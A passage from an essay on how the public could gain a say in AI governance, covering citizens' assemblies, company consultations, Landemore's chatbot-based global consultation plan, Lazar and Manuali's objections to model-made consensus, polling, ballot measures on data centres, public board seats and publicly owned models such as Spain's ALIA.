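A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot to study a question, hear from experts and make recommendations. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people and selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met online for a day to discuss false information, including advertisements in which AI-generated celebrities promoted scams. Participants wanted platforms to take more responsibility. That July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for an advertisement and to disclose the use of deepfakes. The assembly wasn't the only reason for the law, since the government was already worried about fraud, but it discussed a specific problem when officials were ready to act on it.

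Belgium's assembly had worse timing. Sixty randomly selected residents spent three weekends in early 2024 discussing what Europe should do about AI, and the government presented their conclusions to European leaders. By then, negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the main law on the subject, and the European Parliament approved it before the residents had finished. Their report could influence only later policy.

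Assemblies on other subjects show how much their influence depends on what governments do with their recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion, and the government put the constitutional ban to a referendum in 2018, when 66 per cent voted to remove it. President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. If an assembly ruled by itself, citizens who were not drawn by lot couldn't vote its members out. Ireland avoided this problem by leaving the final decision to voters.

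### Can a company make AI governance democratic?

Erman and Furendal think companies can support democratic values but cannot decide for other people. They draw on a distinction between three kinds of authority. Epistemic authority comes from being trusted to know the facts, market authority from economic power, and moral authority from pursuing goals that people generally consider good. OpenAI has epistemic and market authority, but states usually delegate power to bodies with moral authority, such as the Red Cross. A company that consults the public may become more open, but it still represents only itself.

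Ovadya and colleagues give the best reply. They agree that government action is crucial but think it insufficient. Developers know more about their models than governments do and can act faster, some governments are undemocratic, and AI crosses borders, which limits what national laws can do. They suggest that companies could try out new democratic methods that governments adopt later. At Level 3 and above, the company would also no longer make the decision, so its lack of authority would matter less.

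If a company promises to follow the results of a public process, its board can still cancel that promise when it dislikes a result, unless something outside the company holds it to the process. The company would also have chosen the question and the participants, which can settle much of the outcome in advance. If people may choose only between a friendly chatbot and a formal one, their choice binds the company to very little.

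A legislature could keep the advantages that Ovadya and colleagues describe and still meet Erman and Furendal's objection. It could require large developers to hold binding public processes on certain questions, with an independent body writing the questions and selecting the participants. The right to decide would then come from voters, through the legitimacy chain. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires anything like this.

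### Using AI to ask people about AI

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed starting without waiting for such laws. She advised OpenAI's grant programme and thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, more people than any government can talk to at once.

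Landemore's plan has three tiers. In the first, which could take a few months, chatbots would ask people everywhere what AI should do for them and what it should never be allowed to do. AI models would turn the answers into a short draft, with regional versions where views differ. In the second, people would discuss and correct the draft together online, helped by AI facilitators. The third and slowest tier would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft. No court could enforce the result, which Landemore compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments often violate that declaration, but campaigners can cite it against them.

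Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because the users of these products don't represent humanity. A billion users are only about one person in eight. She points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. But American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote, and companies might train their models on the first draft long before a global assembly met.

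Another difficulty is that the models summarising the answers may not reflect the public's values. Landemore cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models scored as more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. She suggests having several models debate the draft to create a record of their disagreements, but a handful of companies would still control all of the models.

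A company also has a conflict of interest when its product asks the public how far to restrict the company. One of Landemore's questions, "What do you want this technology to do for you?", invites people to list benefits, and a friendly chatbot could easily spend longer on those than on limits. An independent body could write the script and publish anonymised answers for others to analyse. It could also ask a random sample of the public, including people who never use AI, the same questions by phone or in person. If the two sets of answers differed, the random sample would be the better guide to what the public thinks.

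In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) want to keep language models "well clear" of formal democratic decisions. They examined projects that used models to summarise opinions, write statements that many people would support, predict how individuals would vote, or guide a discussion. Their main objection is that a model's output gives the losers too little reason to accept the result, and democracy needs that acceptance so that people with conflicting interests can live together. After a majority vote, the losers can see the count. But if a model produces a "consensus", nobody can retrace how it got there, a second run might give a different answer, and somebody may have tampered with it.

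In one project, 84 per cent of participants said a statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally well. Lazar and Manuali point to the other 16 per cent, and suspect that people would be less satisfied if the statement were binding. They also object to software that votes in a person's place because, even if it predicted her views perfectly, she would lose the chance to change her mind by meeting people who disagree with her.

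They are more open to summaries, since a ministry that receives 100,000 comments needs a way to read them. The models they discuss sometimes changed the meaning of comments, and tended to report common opinions while missing rare ones, which might come from the people a policy would harm. Newer models may do better, and a ministry can test that by having staff read a random sample. Even with better models, the objection to a machine-made consensus would remain as long as nobody can check how the model reached it.

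The objection is much weaker if a model only drafts a compromise and people then vote on it, because the losers can still see the count. Lazar and Manuali doubt that this would help much, since politics rarely lacks proposals. They would rather use models outside formal decisions, to translate debates, explain policies or recommend less divisive material online. By their reasoning, the first tier of Landemore's plan is acceptable as a consultation, but not if governments treat the machine's draft as humanity's decision. Landemore, too, wants people to correct the draft with their own arguments.

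### Laws, ballots, boards and public models

Polls suggest that people want someone to have real power over AI companies. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 58 per cent of American adults worried more about the government regulating AI too little than about it regulating too much. But 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly.

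These answers support regulation more clearly than they support assemblies, because telling a pollster that the public should have more control takes no effort, while deliberation takes evenings and weekends. Lazar and Manuali consider people's unwillingness to spend that time a bigger obstacle than any shortage of moderators.

**Ordinary legislation** requires much less of people. They vote every few years, and the resulting laws bind companies whether or not the companies took part in a consultation. Companies can still influence those laws. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and he now wants binding rules modelled on aircraft regulation. A company may sincerely want to be regulated and still prefer rules that suit its own way of working. In 2025 technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, launched a political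 network with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Voters still choose their legislators, but AI companies and their backers pay for much of what voters hear about the issue.

**Ballot measures** let voters decide an issue themselves. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

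Here the people most affected were easy to identify, and they got far more power than participants in any company's forum have had, but only over whether a data centre was built. Refusing a data centre doesn't change how a model behaves, and the company can build in another town that wants the tax revenue. Local votes are better suited to local uses of AI, such as police cameras. Chwalisz points to more than 150 documented examples of local AI governance around the world.

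Money can win ballot measures too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a successful California measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman fears that AI will make such campaigns cheaper and more deceptive. He imagines a European country in 2029 where AI drafts a harsh immigration measure, finds people to sign the petition and fills online forums with invented supporters, and the measure passes with 58 per cent of the vote. Altman values citizen-initiated votes as a safety valve, and to protect them he proposes independent audits and labels for AI-generated content.

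**Public seats on company boards** would give outsiders a say before a company decides to train or release a model. Germany already requires its largest companies to give workers half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The shareholders' side can usually break a tie, so workers have influence without control. A public director at an AI company could also be outvoted, and might have a legal duty to put the company's interests first. Secrecy rules could stop the director from telling the public what the board had done. In 2023, Anthropic created a trust with the power to choose a majority of the company's directors, but the public does not elect the trustees. A stronger version would let a legislature appoint several directors and allow them to report serious dangers to a regulator.

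**Publicly owned AI** would give citizens an alternative to the companies' products, as Lazar and Pascal recommended for AGI. Spain has built a family of open language models, ALIA, on a public supercomputer. The models work in Spanish and in Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician, languages that a private developer may have less reason to serve well. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani use ALIA to show what public investment can achieve, but argue that paying for a model does not give the public control of it. A contractor can still keep secret how the model works, and officials can let a supplier's plans determine its purpose.

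A parliament could set those purposes when it approves the money, for example by putting reliable help with benefit claims ahead of a higher score on a coding test. It could also require the model's managers to publish their results and answer questions every year. Public ownership could also let a government make a widely used chatbot praise ministers or avoid their scandals. An independent board, like those that protect some public broadcasters, would make that harder. France and Italy hold national elections in 2027, and Cominassi and Bani want the parties to put these choices to voters then.
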